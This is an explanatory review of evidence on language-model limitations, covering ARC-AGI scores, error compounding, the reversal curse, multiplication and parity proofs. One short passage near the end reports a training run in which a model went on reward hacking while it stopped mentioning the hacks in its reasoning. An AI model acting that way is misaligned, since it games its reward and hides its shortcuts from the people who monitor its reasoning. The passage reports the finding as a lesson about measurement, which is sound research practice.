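| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
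| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to the developer's models | None at launch | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that score from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 37.6% also appears in ARC Prize's review of 2025.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores partly reflect an unusual formula. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a completed level earns

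level score = [min(1.15, human actions ÷ model actions)]²

and later levels count for more, with the first of five worth only 1/15 of a game. A model that completed just the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score 1/15 × 1/16, or about 0.4%. The scores below 1% in March therefore do not mean that models could do nothing at all. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden, because halving the number of actions can quadruple the score.

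#### What the setup contributed

The standard setup shows a model the game and lets it carry forward its own notes, but does not preserve its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every action and lost its oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a single standard setup keeps comparisons between developers fair.

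Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different uses of the score. Using the same setup for every model suits a ranking, but a test of whether a model has a limitation should let it keep its own reasoning, as it would in a normal product. This kind of help is also not specific to any game. By contrast, researchers hired by ARC Prize built setups around three of the public games. One of these setups raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a different game but left it at 0% on another. A gain that varies so much between games is weak evidence of general ability.

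The setup cannot explain all of the progress. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with a setup that kept its reasoning and summarised older material. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games with a similar setup. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

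#### What targeted training contributed

Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. They can use a model to generate and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of what a test contains. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, correctly treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or colours. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much that material raised its score.

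Competition results show how well specialised systems can do on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry on the private puzzles scored 24% in 2025, using synthetic puzzles and a model of only 4 billion weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% a year later and the winner scored 91.25%. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore poor evidence of general reasoning by themselves, but they are strong evidence against the claim that deep learning systems cannot solve such puzzles.

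### Do small errors doom long tasks?

Compounding errors, one possible reason for the collapses on the Tower of Hanoi, also underlie a broader prediction of failure. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models are "doomed" because they generate text one token at a time and any token may be wrong. If each step is right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to calculate the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

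H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Under the same formula, a model with any constant error rate eventually fails as tasks get longer, but raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it handle tasks ten times as long. That improvement would look tiny on a benchmark of short questions.

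The weak premises are that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning.

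Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Errors were therefore not independent, and the simple formula was too optimistic for these models. Larger models showed this effect too, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

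Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single response. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have had to make only about one error per 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues note that a running sum can in principle be computed in parallel, so the result may not carry over to tasks in which each step depends on the last.

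#### Correcting errors by voting

The second premise fails whenever a system can check its steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a correct answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

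P = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ]

For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives the following results.

| Lead required (k) | Errors after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, with a required lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

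Voting also requires errors to be independent, because it cannot help if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Some steps produced repeated errors more often than chance would predict, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. The team reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had become muddled.

The size of the steps also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on a model's answer to a whole chain of steps helped only a little. A long answer can go wrong in many places, and two attempts rarely agree in every detail. Voting on single moves worked because the researchers knew how to divide the puzzle and supplied the strategy. Few real projects are already divided this way, and in many of them a wrong choice may be more common than the right one.

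LeCun's conclusion therefore holds for a system that generates steps with a fixed error rate and never corrects them. Both conditions depend on how the model is used. The million-move run still used next-token generation, and changing the setup around the model removed the failure.

### Combining familiar parts in new ways

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine known parts in arrangements that were absent from training. For example, a person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can acquire this ability reliably.

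An influential 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, *Faith and Fate*, tested transformers on tasks that chain many simple operations, such as multiplying long numbers. Accuracy fell steeply as the chains grew. The paper attributes this to models matching fragments of calculations seen in training instead of learning a general procedure.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) revisits one of these tasks, choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. The prompt included the full procedure, but accuracy still fell as the list got longer. The decline followed the curve expected from small random errors adding up. A model that has learned a procedure but makes occasional errors could show the same steep decline as one that never learned it, so the decline alone doesn't establish the explanation in *Faith and Fate*.

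Evidence on scale is mixed, partly because results depend on how researchers use the model. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments on translating sentences into formal queries. After fine-tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Larger models did do better when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

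The variety of the training data may matter more than its amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for image models. Models learned to generalize to new combinations when trained on a wider range of combinations, but not when given more images of the same ones. Models trained on enough combinations represented an object as a sum of parts, such as one for its colour and one for its shape. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but a purely additive scheme has only 19 independent quantities to learn, so 19 well-chosen combinations could in principle determine the rest. Existing large models such as CLIP did better than chance but imperfectly. Scale can therefore help if it brings variety, but plotting results against the number of images alone would not show this.

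Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the problem is architectural. A network's weights can be set so that it handles both sentences about John and Mary or only one, and nothing in the architecture favours handling both. They call the architecture indifferent to systematic behaviour, and regard chains of thought and similar techniques as added corrections, like the extra assumptions astronomers once needed to keep the Earth at the centre of their models.

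This shows that the architecture does not guarantee the ability, but training might still produce it, and an engineer may not care which of the two it comes from. Eponon and colleagues go further and say that scale will not resolve the failures, citing the persistent difficulty of ARC puzzles. But scores on ARC-AGI-2, which was designed to test combinations of rules, rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, so this evidence now counts against their claim. It is still unclear how well the ability extends to combinations far from anything in training.

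### Telling a patch from a cure

An old test can't distinguish a cure, which removes the failure mode, from a patch, which removes only errors on familiar questions. Researchers therefore write new variants that no developer could have trained on. These may also be harder, as with GSM-Symbolic. One way to check is to run an older model on both sets, as in this invented case.

| | Errors on old questions | Errors on fresh questions |
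|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 60% |
| Newer model | 5% | 50% |

The older model scores equally well on both sets. The newer one scores 55 points higher on the old questions but only 10 points higher on the fresh ones, so only about 18% of the gain carried over and most of the improvement is specific to the old questions.

The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 was a less clean version of this test. The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop might reflect narrow skill, but some unknown part of it is due to added difficulty, since people took about ten times longer on the newer puzzles.

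Variants should also differ from the original by increasing amounts, since replacing "strawberry" with "cranberry" reveals only the crudest patches. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. Most of the mechanics in the private games do not appear in the public ones, so GPT-6 Astra's score on the private games is better evidence that a failure has been fixed than its score on any public puzzle.

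Repeated use can make a test less reliable even if its questions stay secret. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitions using the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles between 2020 and 2024 gave entrants about 10,000 scores. From each score, entrants could learn a little about which methods worked on those particular puzzles and adjust their systems without seeing the puzzles themselves.

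## Finding the cause by changing training and looking inside the network

Comparing newer models with older ones can show that a failure has gone, but not which change removed it. To find the cause, researchers train two networks that differ only in the feature they suspect and compare how often each one fails. They can also remove one part of a working fix to see whether that part matters (an ablation). Looking inside the networks can suggest what to change next and show whether a fix works as its designers intended. Researchers have applied these methods in detail to two failures: language models' trouble recalling a fact in reverse, and transformers' trouble learning long multiplication.

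### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023, after finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail on "B is A". For instance, a model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may be unable to name Mary Stone's husband. But Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often work out the reverse when the sentence is in the prompt. These models can therefore handle the relation itself, and the failure comes from what training on the sentence stores in the weights.

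The training objective is an obvious suspect. Write the fact as A > B, where A is the source (Tom Smith), B is the target (Mary Stone) and > is the relation. The reverse fact is then B < A. Next-token training on the forward sentence raises

P(B | A >)

but the reverse question depends on

P(A | B <)

and the forward sentence never trains the network to produce A from B. Jeon and colleagues describe an earlier proof about a simplified one-layer transformer. Forward sentences strengthen the weight that leads from A to B but not the separate weight from B to A, so the reverse answer stays at the level of a guess.

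#### Changing the data or the objective

One fix is to add reversed or reworded sentences to the training data. This can work, but it may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases. Another is to change the training objective. Masked training blanks out words anywhere in a sentence and has the network fill them in from the words on both sides, so it sometimes has to produce A from B.

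*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared these objectives. The networks saw many facts in both directions, so they could learn that the relations were reversible. They saw the test facts only forwards and then had to complete them in reverse. In the simplest dataset, 1,000 symbols and 20 relations produced 40,000 short sequences, and the researchers held back the reverse of 200 facts. They also tried a hybrid objective that keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence.

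| Dataset | Next-token training | Masked training | Hybrid | Either fix, with the source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the nonsense words and the celebrities, masked training used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million weights, while next-token training used Gemma 3, which has 4 billion. The networks differed in design, size and earlier training as well as in objective, so differences between the first two columns of results may not come from the objective alone.

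The ablation in the last column is a better test. Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the network and the method but never blanked out the source, so the network never had to predict A from B. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, so access to the words on both sides is not enough to repair the failure.

Another ablation supports the same conclusion. The team trained a masked network without ever blanking out B, then asked it to complete the forward sentence "A > ___". It scored 0% even though B had been visible at every training step, so a network can use a word as context thousands of times without learning to produce it.

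#### What the repaired networks store

A network that answers in both directions might hold a single record of the fact, or it might hold one entry for each direction. To investigate, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activity inside the network just as it was about to answer, and compared pairs of recordings u and v by their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

If the network stored a fact and its reverse as a single record, the activity for "A > B" and "B < A" should be more alike than the activity for unrelated facts. But averaged over 20 facts, the activity for the two directions stayed far apart. The team also subtracted the activity for one direction from the activity for the other. If the network used a standard operation to reverse facts, these differences should have had something in common, so the team trained a simple classifier to tell them from the differences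 between other pairs of facts. In the hybrid, the classifier could not tell reversed pairs from unrelated ones. In the masked network, it mostly confused reversed pairs with pairs of facts about the same source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks probably store the two directions separately. If so, the fix corrects the behaviour by training the network to store the second direction as well, and the network still does not generalise from one direction to the other.

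The recordings are weaker evidence for this than the ablation. One recording comes from a network about to produce B and the other from a network about to produce A, so they would differ somewhat even if both answers came from a shared record. The classifier could also find only linear patterns, as the team acknowledges. The networks had learned more than a loose association between two words, since they never answered "femp" when given "glon are more dangerous than ___", which reverses the order but not the relation. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that someone could call this behaviour real generalisation, however the networks store what they learned.

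Masked training does not fully explain how a network can answer a question in reverse. Filling in "___ is B" teaches it to find A when B is to the right of the blank, but in the reverse question, "B is ___", B is on the left. Jeon and colleagues suspected that the explanation lay in how a transformer represents position, so they changed only that part of a one-layer masked network to test the idea. Each training sequence had ten symbols, with a lowercase letter somewhere before its uppercase partner and zeros everywhere else. The network had to recover the lowercase letter, first in the usual order and then with the two letters swapped.

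| How the network represents position | Usual order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| A learned code for each absolute position | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates attention's inputs according to position | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores by distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

A comparable next-token network scored 0% in the swapped order. In the masked network, the support that B gives to the answer A is

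support = attention paid to B × strength of the link from B to A

With absolute position encodings, the learned link depends on B's position, so training in one order teaches the model little about the other order. With RoPE and ALiBi, position affects only the attention, so the same link works whether B comes before or after the blank. The fix therefore depends on the position encoding as well as on masked training.

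This shared link is consistent with separate storage. The network reuses the link from B to A in different word orders, but the link from A to B is a different weight that the network has to learn separately.

#### Keeping next-token prediction

If the objective were the whole cause, no change of data short of adding the reversed facts should help a next-token model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tested a change of this kind on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They invented 100 married couples and trained the model on three kinds of statement:

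- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The last two are the "identity bridge". They are true of any couple and add no facts, yet the model's accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from near 0% to about 50%.

Ma and colleagues prove that a similar recipe works in a one-layer transformer, because gradient descent tends towards the simplest weights that fit the data. The simplified example below illustrates this with one couple. Each number shows how strongly a name in the question favours a name in the answer.

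| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is Alice** | 1 (identity) | x (reverse fact) |
| **Answer is Bob** | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (identity) |

The training data determine every entry except x. The proof measures simplicity by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for this table is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

This equals about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the simplest solution includes the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the simplest solution has zeros everywhere except for the forward fact.

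Real language models follow this theory only loosely. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. The more natural wording "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all. Models also tended to learn a shortcut, copying the name in the question and answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

The identity bridge result is compatible with the main finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the source is the word to predict, and a network that internally replaces "Alice's husband" with Bob is in effect being trained on the reverse question. But the result is evidence against the stronger claim that developers must give up next-token prediction to fix the failure.

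Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also found that name length matters. When each person in an artificial world had a single symbol as a name, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts that they had seen in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. When each person had a two-token name made of shared parts, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0%. Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer fails to connect a person named in its input with the same person as an answer, and that learning about people with overlapping names causes interference.

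Wang and Sun's success conflicts with Coda-Forno and colleagues' result on abstract symbols, where next-token training also used single symbols but failed. Wang and Sun used more entities, trained for 3 million steps and reported the best score reached during training. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Transformers with masked training largely overcome the reversal curse, so it is not inherent to the architecture. It is probably not inherent to next-token prediction either, though the successes so far either used single-token names or worked for only about half of ordinary names. The curse persists when a model learns ordinary names from sentences that run in only one direction. Users can often avoid it by putting the relevant sentence in the prompt.

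### Four-digit multiplication

Multiplication allows a cleaner test because the same small network can fail or succeed depending on its training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer immediately. The networks read and wrote the digits from right to left, as people do when they multiply on paper.

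Call the digits of the two numbers aᵢ and bⱼ and those of the answer cₖ, counting from zero at the right. Each column of the calculation works as follows:

sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = tₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊tₖ ÷ 10⌋

Here rₖ is the carry, which starts at zero, and tₖ is the column's total including the carry from the column before. For 8331 × 5015, the steps are:

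| Column k | Products | Sum sₖ | Carry in | Total tₖ | Digit cₖ | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Learned early |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | Learned early |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | Learned later |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | Never learned |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | Never learned |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | Never learned |
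| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | Never learned |
| 7 | None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Learned early |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 41,779,965. The middle digits are hard because each depends on many products. The digit in column 3, for example, depends on ten of them, four in its own column and six that affect the carry. The leftmost digit is probably easier because the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine it.

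With standard training, on questions and answers alone, the network got fewer than 1% of answers completely right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. Training had stalled before the network learned the middle digits. Overfitting was not the cause, because the network did equally badly on its training examples.

Another network with the same architecture reached 100% accuracy. It was trained by implicit chain of thought, which at first includes written steps between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, these steps give the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of the steps after each pass through the data, until only questions and answers were left and the network multiplied without writing any steps. The architecture can therefore represent a solution, and the earlier network failed because its training did not find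 one.

#### From a difference inside the network to a repair

To find out what the successful network had learned, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits of the successful network's answers responded to the digits they should depend on, while the failed network lacked some of these dependencies. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity, could also estimate the column totals tₖ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

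The successful network's attention showed how it combined the digits. Each head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their product at an intermediate position. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer. For the digit in column 2, for example, one position held information about 1×0 and 3×1, and another about 3×5.

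These differences might still have been side effects of success. Bai and colleagues therefore turned their explanation into a change in training. They returned to questions and answers without written steps and added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for representing the column totals:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (estimated tₖ − true tₖ)²

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The same two-layer architecture now reached 99%, and it learned the middle digits last. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because supplying what the failed network lacked removed the failure.

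The experiment does not fully identify the cause, though. The extra term encourages the network to combine distant digits, but it also specifies which intermediate quantity to calculate. Bai and colleagues emphasise distance, but the network might equally have had difficulty learning to calculate the column totals unaided, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that the fix works only for multiplication.

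#### Does scale help?

Bai and colleagues write that scaling does not help, because a network with 12 layers also scored below 1%. In the same sentence, they cite an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights levelled off at 95%. They present this as a further failure, and 95% is poor for arithmetic, but a rise from under 1% to 95% does not suggest that scaling is useless.

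It isn't clean evidence that scale works either. The 2-billion-weight model came from a different team, and the paper gives no details of its training, so more than size may have differed. In the paper's own experiment, going from 2 layers to 12 did not help when the networks trained on 80,800 questions and answers.

Other changes to training have worked. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites a team that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as writing the answer in reverse order, adding layers and starting with shorter numbers. The transformer architecture itself therefore does not cause the failure, at least for numbers of a fixed length.

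#### Changing the layout

Wei also argues that multiplication requires a network to connect distant digits only because the numbers are written in a single line. Wei instead puts binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid, where the cell in row i and column j contains aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column and carries move one row down that column, so every operation involves only neighbouring cells.

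The calculation 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, shows how this works. All four products are 1, so the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0, with the units at the top. The other two products move diagonally into it, making 1, 2, 1, 0. Since 2 is not a binary digit, the second row keeps 0 and carries 1 down, making 1, 0, 2, 0. The third row does the same, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 1 + 8 = 9.

Wei trained a network with only 321 parameters to apply this rule. The network learned from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then multiplied correctly in every test, including tests with 4,096-bit numbers. This shows far better generalisation to longer numbers than the fixed-length successes do.

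The result supports Wei's claim that the difficulty depends on how the problem is laid out, but the experiment differs from Bai and colleagues' in several ways at once. The grid already contains the partial products, the numbers are binary, and the network is trained on the correct result of every step. The network also applies its rule repeatedly, using more steps for longer numbers, while the two-layer transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each digit.

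Wei changed the architecture separately. Transformers with 6,625 parameters learned to predict single steps perfectly on the same grid, but they failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule repeatedly. The grid layout alone is therefore not enough. Wei argues that layout and architecture have to suit each other, and the experiments support this for multiplication.

### When the sign disappears but the failure remains

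Each of these tests measured the failure directly, by checking answers. If researchers measure only a sign of a failure, a change to training can seem to fix it when it hasn't. This happened with reward hacking in a small training run at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone who searched only the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

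Google also did a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

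## Proving a limit and reading what the proof covers

A proof is the strongest evidence that a limitation is fundamental, but it is about a mathematical model of a network. Its conclusion applies to a real network only where the model matches that network. Six questions help a reader check the match.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which model does the proof describe? | Proofs often simplify attention or leave out standard parts of a transformer |
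| How precisely does the model store numbers? | Rounding can erase small differences between long inputs |
| How much computation can it use? | Extra layers or a chain of thought may remove the limit |
| How long must the input be? | Some proofs guarantee failure only on inputs longer than anyone will use |
| What does the proof take for granted? | A conditional proof holds only if its unproved assumption is true |
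| Does it concern expressivity or learnability? | Weights that solve a task may exist even if training never finds them |

### Parity

In the parity task, a network must decide whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is odd. For 1011 the answer is 1 (odd), and for 1001 it is 0 (even). Minsky and Papert used the task to show the limits of much simpler networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), transformers in earlier experiments consistently had trouble learning parity, and those that learned it on short strings failed on longer ones. Older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, learned it easily.

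Parity is unusual because flipping any single bit always changes the answer. Researchers measure this with average sensitivity, the number of bits whose individual flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. Average sensitivity is n for parity but roughly √n for majority, the task of deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s, because a single flip changes the majority only when the counts are nearly equal.

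#### Whether a transformer can represent it

Michael Hahn gave the first negative answer in 2020, for transformers with hard attention, in which each position reads only from the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that some input bits can be set so that they draw all of the attention, and the output then doesn't depend on some of the remaining bits. Since parity depends on every bit, such a transformer with any fixed number of layers must fail on some long strings.

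Hahn also proved a weaker result for soft attention, the kind real transformers use, which spreads its weight over all positions. Without layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a network, flipping one bit changes the output at other positions by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The difference between "odd" and "even" therefore fades as strings get longer.

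Layer normalisation can magnify that difference again. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak used soft attention to construct a two-layer transformer that computes parity. In outline, the first layer averages the bits, which gives the fraction of 1s, k/n. Each position i also carries the number i/n, so the position where i/n equals k/n can indicate whether k is odd. This construction doesn't contradict Hahn's proof, because the two results apply to different models.

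*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) strengthens earlier results on when transformers can and cannot compute parity. It proves that a one-layer transformer cannot, even with unlimited precision. A single layer of attention produces ratios of weighted sums of the bits, so its answer changes only when such sums cross a boundary, and most strings are not close to one. The layer's average sensitivity is therefore at most about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, while parity's is n. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity without the unrealistic features of earlier designs. It works with causal masking, the rule in language models that each position can read only earlier ones.

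| Layers | Assumptions | Can compute parity at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed number | Hard attention | No |
| 1 | Soft attention | No |
| 2 | Soft attention; position codes that depend on the input's length | Yes |
| 4 | Soft attention; position codes that do not depend on length; no layer normalisation | Yes |

#### Why training rarely finds it

Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that let a transformer compute parity, but training did not find them. Hahn and Rofin explain this by proving that if a transformer computes parity, tiny random changes to its weights greatly alter its outputs on long strings. With outputs of +1 and −1, the average squared change is at least about 1, the same as if every output changed to 0, halfway between the two answers.

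Training moves weights in small steps, so Hahn and Rofin argue that it is unlikely to find such an isolated solution. The theorem does not cover this claim about training. It describes sufficiently wide networks as input length grows without limit. Their experiments support the claim, since training on longer strings made solutions more fragile for parity but not for majority.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many strings for which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and they conclude that parity is "provably unlearnable".

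The same theorem also rules out repeating the first bit of a string, a task that Hahn and Rofin report transformers learn well. The theorem can be correct and still be a poor guide to what training achieves, because Kövér and colleagues require the right answer by a fixed margin at every length, while a trained network only has to be right at the lengths it encounters. Another of their results covers layer normalisation as used in practice, with a small constant that prevents division by zero. With that constant, their definition excludes every task except giving the same answer to all strings. It therefore excludes majority, which they themselves trained transformers to learn.

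Their definition also helps explain why Kozachinskiy and colleagues could construct a network for parity without layer normalisation. That construction counts as successful if the right answer is the most probable, even if only slightly.

#### Writing the running parity

The difficulty mostly disappears if the network can write down the parity so far after reading each bit.

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
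|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry in the second row depends only on the previous entry and the new bit, so every step has sensitivity 2, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin note that the fragile solutions disappear when a transformer has such a scratchpad.

The network still has to be accurate, because each slip reverses the running parity until another slip reverses it back. If a fraction e of steps goes wrong at random, the final answer is right with probability

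½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ]

With one error per 1,000 steps, a string of 1,000 bits gives the right answer only 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

Transformers that must answer immediately cannot compute parity if they use hard attention with a fixed number of layers, or a single layer of soft attention. Deeper transformers with soft attention can represent parity, but ordinary training on questions and answers alone rarely finds a solution that works on long strings.

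### State tracking

Parity is the simplest example of state tracking, which means updating a record as changes arrive. A harder example is following five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them. Reading code also requires state tracking, since a variable's value depends on every assignment so far.

#### TC0 and NC1

Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which also process an input in layers. A circuit consists of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Two classes of problem are relevant here, both defined by circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

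- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output the majority of their inputs.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of layers.

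*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, all of which are also in NC1. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits. Because the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so does the combined circuit.

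This bound assumes that precision, the number of bits used to store each number, grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If precision stays fixed, the transformer cannot average over long inputs, because each position's share of the attention eventually rounds to zero. It then has no equivalent of majority gates, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs to compute parity. The choice of precision alone therefore determines whether the bound excludes parity.

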